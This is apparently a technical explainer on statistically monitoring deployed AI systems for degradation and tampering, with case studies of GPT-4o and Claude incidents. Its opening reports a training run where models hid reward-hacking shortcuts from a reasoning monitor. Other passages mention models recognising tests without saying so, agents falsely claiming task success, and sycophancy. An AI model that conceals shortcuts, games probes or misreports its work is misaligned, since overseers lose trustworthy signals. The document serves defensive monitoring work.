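### Written reasoning and signals kept out of training

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can search it for signs of cheating. In a small Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, which was not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main results:

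| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to cheating in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without any mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the shortcuts became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number with no mention in the reasoning then rose from 11 to 46, while the number with a mention fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted terms related to cheating would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a state-space model, the drop in how often the reasoning mentions shortcuts is a change in the rule that produces observations from the state. A filter that assumes a constant rule will wrongly attribute it to a change in the state.

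In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, although it comes from only two runs. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A developer can apply the same principle to other signals by keeping at least one of them out of both training and the choice between versions, which is a mild form of training. Suppose a developer runs the same 200 probes on 20 candidate versions, all with a true pass rate of 90%, and releases the one with the highest score. By chance alone, that score will average about 94%. If the candidates also differ in how easily they recognise the probes, the developer will tend to pick one that recognises them well. Scoring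 the chosen version on new probes corrects for chance, but it may not correct for this recognition.

Written reasoning may become less useful to a monitor even if nobody penalises it. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

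### Prompts from real users

A system is less likely to recognise a probe if the prompt came from a real user. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* describes a test on 50,000 anonymised prompts, randomly sampled from those of free-tier users of Google's AI Studio. Judge models checked the reasoning and responses for several kinds of behaviour. Many of the cases they flagged were probably false positives.

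If the judge's error rate stays constant, false positives largely cancel in a comparison between dates, though they add noise. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of responses and the true rate of misconduct doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. On 50,000 prompts, the number of flags rises from about 550 to 600. The standard deviation is about 23, so the rise is just over two standard deviations. A CUSUM could detect an increase of this size after a few such tests.

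Replaying a single prompt leaves out the earlier conversation and the user's files. Testing an agent also requires tools, and the agent may recognise a simulated mailbox or database as a test. Scoring live responses avoids both problems because there is no separate test. If a system behaves well because any response might be scored, its users benefit too. The main drawback, as with any scoring of live traffic, is that it requires access to private conversations.

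### Reading internal activations

A model that gives the same answers in two modes may still have different internal activations in each. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate activations into text using two copies of the model under study. The first copy describes an activation in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training the two together to make the reconstruction accurate favours descriptions that contain the relevant information.

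In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward truthful or readable descriptions, so the team checked these findings with other methods.

Even a weak internal signal can separate modes that look identical from outside. Suppose a probe on the model's activations flags 2% of sessions in the healthy mode and 3% in the harmful one. With 200 sessions a day, a switch to the harmful mode raises the average from four flags a day to six. By Lorden's formula, a detector that averages one false alarm every 465 days would take about two weeks to detect the change.

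This calculation assumes that the healthy rate stays at 2%. Harmless retraining can shift activations, as Kaplan's medical-advice experiment showed, so the operator needs a new baseline after each known update. Training a model to avoid the flags could also repeat the problem with written reasoning. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

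### How much harm can a small change do?

A change can also escape notice because it is small. *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) cites a demonstration in which false GPS signals slowly took a yacht off its route. Each error was small, but the yacht's distance from its route kept growing.

For a fall of $\delta$ standard deviations, Lorden's limit on the delay is about $2\ln(A)/\delta^2$ days, which grows without bound as $\delta$ approaches zero. The formula applies only when the false-alarm interval $A$ is much longer than the delay, so the smaller the change, the longer $A$ must be. If $A$ is fixed, the average delay levels off at about $A$ as $\delta$ shrinks, because the monitor will eventually raise an alarm by chance after the change, and such an alarm is not evidence that the system has changed.

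Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, give exact formulas for a CUSUM that receives evidence continuously. With threshold $h$ on the log-likelihood ratio,

$$A = \frac{2(e^h - h - 1)}{\delta^2}, \qquad \text{delay} = \frac{2(e^{-h} + h - 1)}{\delta^2}.$$

The next table applies them to the 200 daily probes, with a false-alarm interval of 465 days. It also assumes that the system handles 10,000 live requests a day and that their pass rate falls by the same amount.

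| Fall in the true pass rate (points) | Average delay (days) | Extra failures before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 27 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 3,300 |
| 0.2 | 166 | 3,300 |
| 0.1 | 259 | 2,600 |
| 0.02 | 408 | 800 |

As the fall gets smaller, the total number of extra failures first rises, because halving the fall more than doubles the detection delay. The total then declines, because the delay can't grow much further once it approaches the false-alarm interval. The maximum is about 3,500 extra failures. An operator can compare this with the roughly 105,000 failures a healthy system would produce over the same 105 days and decide whether the difference matters, which it may not for a shopping assistant.

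The maximum is proportional to the square root of the false-alarm interval and to the noise in the daily score. Making false alarms four times as rare doubles the maximum, and sending four times as many independent probes halves it. These figures are optimistic, since they assume an exact baseline and a CUSUM tuned to each size of fall. With a moving baseline there may be no maximum, because a gradual change can enter the baseline unnoticed, as it did in the simulations by Helm and colleagues.

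Counting failures is also the wrong measure when a single failure can be disastrous. If one response in 10,000 discloses another customer's data, that is about one leak a day, but the pass rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points. Even if the probes were perfectly representative, 200 a day would include such a response only once every 50 days on average. The operator needs to check every response or limit which data the system can reach. Anthropic's report describes both kinds of protection for its internal use of AI, including automated monitoring after the event, sandboxes (isolated environments) and classifiers that can block an action.

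### Looking for patterns within the limits

Falsified readings can stay within a detector's limits and still lack the randomness of genuine ones. Bonczek and Bezzo's CUSIGN method checks for this lack of randomness. At each step it squares the innovation, scales it by its expected variance and compares the result with a reference value. If the reference is the median, a healthy system's results should exceed it half the time. A counter goes up by one after each result above the reference and down by one after each result below it, but not below zero. When the counter reaches a threshold, such as three, the method records an alarm and resets the counter. A second counter tracks low results in the same way.

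Even on a healthy system, a counter with a limit of three records an alarm every 12 observations on average, so a single alarm means little. CUSIGN therefore checks for a change in the alarm rate.

The method detects a change in spread better than a small shift in the average. If someone replaced the daily probe scores with invented ones that had half the usual spread, only 18% of the squared innovations would exceed their usual median, instead of 50%, which would soon be obvious. But squaring removes the direction of an innovation, so if the innovations averaged 0.2 standard deviations below zero, the share above the median would rise only from 50% to 51%. An operator worried about a small, lasting fall should therefore use a test that keeps the direction, such as counting negative innovations, whose share would rise from 50% to 58%.

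Bonczek and Bezzo tested CUSIGN together with CUSUM on a simulated ground vehicle, using a Kalman filter with an accurate model of the vehicle's motion and noise. Operators rarely have anything comparable for a language model, so ordinary dependence between scores could look like falsification.

### How many channels can be false?

An operator often has several channels of information about an AI system, such as probe scores, a judge's ratings, action logs and user complaints. An attacker may control some of them. Control engineers have studied the same problem in power stations and vehicles.

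Suppose five channels measure the same pass rate without noise. Three report 84% and two report 90%. If at most two channels can be false, the true rate must be 84%. If three can be false, either rate is possible. The operator therefore needs at least $2q+1$ channels to recover the true rate when up to $q$ of them may be false. Detecting that something is wrong is easier, because it takes only one correct channel that disagrees with the others.

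Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi extended this argument to systems that change over time in *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks* (2014). Using the matrices $F$ and $H$ from the Kalman filter, an operator with $T$ rounds of noiseless readings can recover the state despite $q$ false sensors if, for every $x \neq 0$,

$$\#\{\,i : (H F^k x)_i \neq 0 \text{ for some } k < T\,\} > 2q.$$

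Here $x$ is the difference between two possible starting states, and the left side counts the sensors whose readings would ever differ between them. If only two sensors' readings differ between the states and one of those sensors gives false readings, the operator can't know which to believe. So no method can reliably recover the state when half or more of the sensors give false readings.

An AI monitor should count only the channels that can detect a given fault. An operator with five channels, only two of which covered long sessions, could not have tolerated even one false channel when looking for Claude Code's idle-session bug. Channels that share a weakness, such as three judges built on the same model, also count as one because they can all fail together.

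### One false channel in a CUSUM

False channels can also disrupt change detection. Bayraktar and Lai consider several sensors that report to a central CUSUM, which adds up all their evidence. A single false sensor can push the total upwards even when nothing has changed, so the total reaches the alarm threshold in a time roughly proportional to the threshold. The operator then has to raise the threshold in proportion to the desired interval between false alarms, and the detection delay grows with it. Without the false sensor, the delay would grow only with the logarithm of that interval.

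One defense against a compromised sensor is to run a separate CUSUM for each sensor and raise the final alarm only when a second sensor also signals a change. If only one sensor is compromised, it cannot trigger the final alarm by itself.

Suppose five independent channels each send 200 probes a day, and the true pass rate falls by 2.1 points. For a false-alarm interval of 465 days, the formulas give these delays:

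| Method | Channels | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| One CUSUM for all evidence | All honest | 2.4 days |
| One CUSUM for all evidence | One false | At least 179 days |
| Wait for a second alarm | One false | At most about 23 days |

Protecting against one false channel therefore slows detection considerably when none of the five is false, because the operator gives up most of the benefit of combining their evidence. With more channels, the operator can recover some of that benefit by dividing them into three groups, running a CUSUM on each group and waiting until two groups have raised an alarm. By the same formulas, grouping nine channels this way lowers the upper limit on the delay from about 26 days to 8.

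If as many as $m$ channels may be false, the operator waits for $m+1$ alarms. This works only if $m$ is less than half the total, since the false channels could otherwise stay silent and keep the count from reaching $m+1$. The guarantee holds whatever an attacker does with the false channels, but it assumes that the others are independent and that the change affects all of them. An AI fault that shows up in only one channel would never produce a second alarm. The operator can inspect a channel that raises a lone alarm and reserve the automatic response for two alarms.

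### Robust filters

An ordinary Kalman filter lets one false score move its estimate by any amount. If the marking script fails and records 0% on a day when the estimate is 90%, a filter with a gain of 0.21 lowers the estimate by 19 points. A robust filter limits the influence of unusual innovations. One simple version is

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + K \max\bigl(-c,\ \min(c,\, e_t)\bigr).$$

If $c$ is two standard deviations of the innovation (4.7 points), no single score can move the estimate by more than one point.

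The limit has little effect on the response to moderate changes. After an overnight fall from 90% to 84%, it reduces the first day's correction from 1.3 points to 1.0. But after a real collapse to 50%, the robust estimate would still be about 85% five days later, while the ordinary filter's estimate would have fallen to 62%. The operator should therefore raise an alarm when the filter limits several innovations in a row. The limit also doesn't stop small, persistent errors. If every score is three points too high, the estimate will end up three points too high.

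An operator with several channels can feed the filter the median of their readings. If there are five channels and none is false, the median's standard deviation is about 20% larger than the mean's. If one is false, it can shift the median by an average of only about 0.6 points when each channel sends 200 probes, but it can shift the mean without limit. The median fails once three of the five are false.

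In *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018) point out that earlier robust Kalman filters can lose track of the state when false readings are extreme enough, and can't distinguish an attack from random outliers. The second weakness matters because an operator can discard a random outlier but needs to investigate an attack.

One method runs two Kalman filters in parallel on readings from a power grid's meters. One filter assumes no attack has occurred. The other assumes an attack began at an unknown time, estimates which meters it affects and by how much, and corrects their readings. A CUSUM-type test compares the two explanations. In simulations, the method responded quickly to false data and added noise.

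The design depends on a good model of the grid, in which the readings of different meters constrain one another. An AI system's probe scores, complaints and logs are much more loosely related. The median and the limit on innovations don't need such a model, so they are easier to apply to AI systems, though they would still need to be tested there.

### Secret test signals

An attacker who replaces live sensor readings with old, healthy ones can defeat a monitor that checks only whether the readings look normal. *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli, 2009) proposes a defence that adds a small random signal to the commands that control a machine. Only genuine readings respond to the current signal, so the operator can check for that response.

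The signal disturbs the machine. In the linear model, it increases the control cost in proportion to its variance. A weaker signal causes less disturbance but takes longer to detect among the noise.

Other schemes keep part of the measurement secret. Bonczek and Bezzo describe a 2014 proposal by Miao and colleagues to pass sensor outputs through a coding matrix that attackers don't know. For stored AI logs, a digital signature is a simpler way to show that nobody has altered a record since the software signed it, though it can't show that the record was true when it was signed.

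An operator could adapt the random signal to daily probes. Suppose there are two sets of 200 prompts, with expected pass rates of 90% and 84%. Each morning a secret coin toss $s_t$, equal to +1 or −1, determines which set goes out. If the reported scores really come from today's probes,

$$y_t = 87 + 3 s_t + w_t.$$

The operator estimates the response by averaging $s_t(y_t - 87)$ over several days. The average should be close to 3 for genuine scores and close to 0 for scores that don't depend on the coin. With noise of about 2.1 points a day, the standard error after ten days is 0.7 points, so the two cases are more than four standard errors apart.

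The check would also reveal an accidental fault, such as a cache that keeps returning last week's results. The operator has to maintain baselines for two sets of probes and keep the coin tosses secret from anyone who could alter the scores. The check is only analogous to Mo and Sinopoli's method, which used a physical model of how a machine responds to a signal. Here the operator has to measure the difference between the two sets, and do so again after each update.

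A secret signal can show only that the scores come from the current system. A model that detected both sets of probes could behave worse with real users, and its scores would still follow the coin toss as expected because it would be answering the probes itself.

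## Testing the monitor and handling its alarms

The secret coin toss checks that the scores are genuine, but it doesn't measure how often the monitor raises a false alarm or how soon it would detect a real decline. An operator can measure the false alarm rate by running the monitor on periods known to be stable, and the detection delay by running it on changes introduced deliberately.

### Replaying stable periods

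If a monitor raises no alarm in $T$ healthy days, the operator can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm interval is longer than about $T/3$ days. Confirming an interval of 465 days would therefore take almost four years without an alarm, and few AI systems stay the same for that long. The operator can build longer records by drawing week-long blocks at random from a few healthy months. Whole weeks preserve weekly cycles and most of the dependence between neighbouring days, but the longer records can't include a disturbance that didn't occur in those months.

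The operator also needs separate data for setting the threshold and for testing it. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) reports a trial on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with three random seeds. Each threshold was set on two healthy runs and tested on the third. Although the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations wide, all three tests produced a false alarm. On one of the measures, the first run was at 814.2 and the other two at about 813, while the standard deviation within a run was only 0.5. Measuring each run from its own starting level removed one false alarm, and the other two came after 140 and 240 steps. The detection delay was at most 60 steps, so the monitor had some value, but three runs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

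The test data should also include runs from a model that was not used in calibration, since Dubey's agent monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs after a switch to such a model.

### Injecting known changes

An operator can imitate a two-point fall in the pass rate by sending one probe in ten to a weaker model that passes only 70% of probes. The weaker model's answers go through the same judge, software and chart as the others, so this tests the whole monitor. Raising the share gradually imitates a slow decline. CUSUM's detection delay varies by several days around its average, so an operator would need about thirty of these tests, starting on different dates, to measure that average to within roughly a day.

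A monitor's detection delay depends on where the count starts. In an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), a question-answering model began to receive harder prompts at step 200, and its error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The proposed method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the alternative. Its delay was therefore about 300 steps from the start of the change, or about 220 from when the error rate passed the permitted level.

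An operator who injects a change knows exactly when it started, but someone has to estimate when a natural failure started. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) examined responses in which language models fell into repetitive text. A judge model marked where the repetition began, and a human reviewer checked its marks. For one model, Apertus, the judge was at least 256 tokens off in 13 of 139 responses, and in ten of those it was 380 to 1,250 tokens late. When the mark was late, an alarm raised after the repetition had started could count as an early warning. Correcting the marks lowered the share of Apertus failures with a warning by up to 12 percentage points.

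A short detection delay is also worthless if the detector raises alarms all the time. On the electricity data used by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, four detectors found the change in the correct week in every configuration, but they also flagged every test week before it. Success on artificial data didn't guarantee success on real data. ADWIN caught every abrupt artificial change immediately, without a false alarm. On the flight data, it raised false alarms on one of the two days before the change with one classifier and on both days with the other four. Injecting changes into the operator's own records is therefore better than relying on simulated records.

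A monitoring report should state:

- what the monitor scores, through which model name or product, and how much the score varies on an unchanged system
- the dates of the baseline, and whether it moves
- the false-alarm interval (or the share of healthy runs flagged, for short runs) and how much healthy data supports it
- the average delay at that false-alarm interval for several sizes and speeds of change, and the share of changes missed
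- the same results on a model not used for calibration
- every alarm so far, with its cause if known

### The alarm budget

An operator who tracks ten areas of behaviour in five models, each through two products, has 100 series to monitor. If the series are independent and each raises a false alarm every 465 days on average, the operator gets a false alarm every 4.65 days on average, or 78 a year. If five real changes also occur each year and each raises one alarm, 94% of alarms are false.

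The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. For a fall of one standard deviation, Lorden's formula implies that making false alarms ten times as rare adds about 4.6 days (ln(10)/0.5) to the detection delay. The table applies a standard approximation for CUSUM to the 100 series.

| False-alarm interval of each series (days) | False alarms per year across 100 series | Average delay (days) |
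|---|---|---|
| 465 | 78 | 10.4 |
| 3,000 | 12 | 14.0 |
| 46,500 | 0.8 | 19.5 |

The thresholds can differ between series. If the ten most important series keep an interval of 465 days between false alarms and the other 90 move to 9,000, there is about one false alarm a month across all 100. The detection delay stays at 10.4 days for the important series and rises to about 16 for the others.

Pooling combines series into fewer charts. Suppose the operator averages the 100 series in ten groups of ten and gives each group's chart a false-alarm interval of 465 days. The ten charts together then produce a false alarm every 46 days. Averaging reduces the noise, so the delay in detecting a fall that affects a whole group drops from 10.4 days to about 2.5. But if only one series in the group falls, the other nine dilute it and the delay rises to about 94 days. Pooling therefore works best for series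 that are likely to fail together, such as those from the same model.

A third approach limits the *false-discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged series in which nothing has changed. For operators with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues recommend two such methods, SAFFRON and e-BH. SAFFRON handles tests that arrive one after another. The e-BH method can use the imaginary wealth from the betting tests described earlier. With $n$ series and a permitted rate $\alpha$, it sorts them by wealth and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th highest wealth is at least

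$$\frac{n}{\alpha k}.$$

The method then flags the top $k$ series. With 100 series and a rate of 10%, a series that rises alone must reach a wealth of 1,000 to be flagged, but if ten rise together, each must reach only 100. After a fall of one standard deviation, the logarithm of the wealth grows by half a unit a day on average. A bet that starts on the day of the fall takes about 14 days to reach 1,000 and 9 to reach 100, compared with 5 days to reach the threshold of 10 for a single series. The method is most useful when several series often change at once. If real changes are rare and isolated, it works much like a higher threshold. Its bets also have to be restarted from time to time, because they lose wealth during long healthy periods.

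If the series share a judge or a server, they aren't independent. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but the alarms tend to come in bursts.

For individual agent runs, the acceptable number of alarms depends on how many transcripts people can read. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested detectors for agents that report success on a task they have failed. A small text classifier that flagged 10% of runs found 72% of these cases, and half of its flags were false alarms. At 1,000 runs a day, staff would have to read 100 transcripts to find 50 real cases. The best language-model judge found 13% of the cases at the same flag rate, little better than the 10% expected from flagging runs at random.

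### Finding the cause of an alarm

The first step after an alarm is to run the probes again. The scores that triggered the alarm are likely to be low partly by chance, so only new scores give a fair estimate of the current pass rate. With 2,000 new responses, the standard error is about 0.7 points, which is small enough to distinguish 87.9% from 90%. If the fall persists, four comparisons help to locate the cause. The one that takes the least effort comes first, and the later ones depend on the measuring tool working correctly.

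| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tool | Re-mark stored answers from before the fall | The old answers now score lower |
| Inputs | Run stored requests and documents through today's system | The old inputs score normally, but new ones don't |
| Model or serving software | Send the same requests to another version, server type or product | One version or route scores lower |
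| Users | Compare sessions of similar length and set-up before and after the fall | The difference disappears |

An unchanged judge can still give misleading scores if the system's style changes. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the judges gave agents more credit for completing a task when the agents confidently claimed success, whether or not they had succeeded. The operator should therefore check a sample of recent answers against real outcomes as well as re-marking old ones.

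"Inputs" covers more than the user's request, so the operator also needs stored copies of the documents and tool results that the system received.

Comparing two versions takes more data than detecting the fall. Reliably confirming a two-point difference requires about 3,500 independent responses from each version. A company that owns the system can also compare its components. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a week-long investigation at OpenAI after users complained that Codex, its programming agent, had become worse. Overall product metrics showed no decline. The team tested each type of hardware, successive versions of the software, the agent with and without web search, and two months of prompt changes. They also compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months.

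The investigation found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, a finding that user retention data for Codex partly supported, so OpenAI removed it. A separate bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. People were also connecting more tools, and in a growing share of sessions the software replaced the conversation so far with a summary to free up space. Tests confirmed that performance declined with each summary. Part of the apparent decline may therefore have come from more frequent summaries and more complex set-ups.

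An outside operator can check the provider's status page, though it may not explain the fault. When OpenAI opened an incident for GPT-6.1 Sol on October 27, 2026, its first notice gave no cause (*6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*, 2026). If the harm could be serious and an older version is available, the operator should switch back to it before finishing the diagnosis.

The cause of an alarm also determines what to do with the baseline. After a false alarm or a repair, the operator restarts the running total but keeps the old baseline. If the judge has changed, the new judge re-scores the old answers so that the baseline is comparable with new scores. If someone has examined a change and accepted it, the operator sets a new baseline using only scores from after the change.

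### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its tests. OpenAI measured skills such as mathematics and programming, ran safety tests, and gave the model to a small group of users. The results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user data.

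OpenAI completed the release on April 25. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded from two days of monitoring and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional trial phase for some releases, and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user data look good.

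Judging from OpenAI's account, change-point detection would probably not have helped with the measures it had. A CUSUM for falls in user approval would have stayed near zero, because the trial users approved of the update. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, so the trial partly measured something the model had been trained to improve. OpenAI needed a sycophancy score. It knew when the model changed, so it could have compared the old and new versions directly on a fixed set of probes before release.

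### Claude, August and September 2025

Three bugs in Anthropic's serving software degraded Claude's answers in the late summer of 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives their dates:

| Fault | Introduced | Fixed or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Some Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong type of server | August 5 | From September 4 |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | August 25 | September 2 |
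| A compiler bug sometimes discarded the most likely token | August 25–26 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) |

The server fault first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how requests were distributed made the fault much worse, and the share of affected requests peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than the average user.

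Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. These measures missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't investigate until late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), its public incident log, lists the incident as resolved on September 17.

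Afterwards, Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters before release.

Nobody has replayed the incident, but the published figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly 200 daily probes would have detected it. Even if every misrouted request had failed, the first stage would have lowered the pass rate by only 0.7 points, which a well-tuned CUSUM would have taken about six weeks to detect. The fault grew much larger after 24 days. If misrouted requests then failed 20 points more often and their share of traffic stayed at its 16% peak, detection would have taken five to six days, about as long as Anthropic took to deploy the first fix. Running 200 probes every hour could have reduced this to several hours.

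Separating the scores by server type would probably have helped more. With 200 responses from each of two server types, a 20-point difference is more than five standard errors, even if one type handles only 0.8% of the traffic. An outside operator can't make this comparison, because the API doesn't normally reveal which type of server answered.

More frequent probes would also have helped with the short fault in Opus 4.1. Willison (2025) calculates from Anthropic's notice that the fault lasted 56.5 hours, long enough for only two or three daily scores. A count of Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts could have revealed the character bug without measuring answer quality. A log of software changes beside a chart of complaints would have made the coincidence on August 29 easier to see.

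### Claude Code, March and April 2026

The three Claude Code faults described at the beginning resemble the 2025 incident, but they came from the product, not the servers. The lower reasoning setting lasted 34 days, the bug that discarded reasoning lasted 15 days, and the instruction to keep answers short lasted four days. By the time Anthropic published its explanation, some users had cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026).

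Anthropic's own tests had already shown that the lower reasoning setting slightly reduced performance, and it accepted the loss in return for faster answers. A monitor could have measured the decline, but it couldn't have predicted whether users would accept the tradeoff. Anthropic reversed the decision after users complained.

The short-answer instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the 3% loss only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. The bug that discarded reasoning had also passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the software displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

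Anthropic now plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to have more of its staff use the same version as customers. Changes that could reduce the model's performance will also get a longer trial period and a gradual release.

Testing resumed sessions would plausibly have caught the reasoning bug sooner, though this too is an inference. Suppose Anthropic had resumed 40 test sessions a day after more than an hour idle, using the public version of Claude Code, and the bug had lowered their pass rate by 20 percentage points. A CUSUM on those sessions alone would have raised an alarm in about two days. But Anthropic would have had to include idle sessions in the tests before knowing that they mattered.
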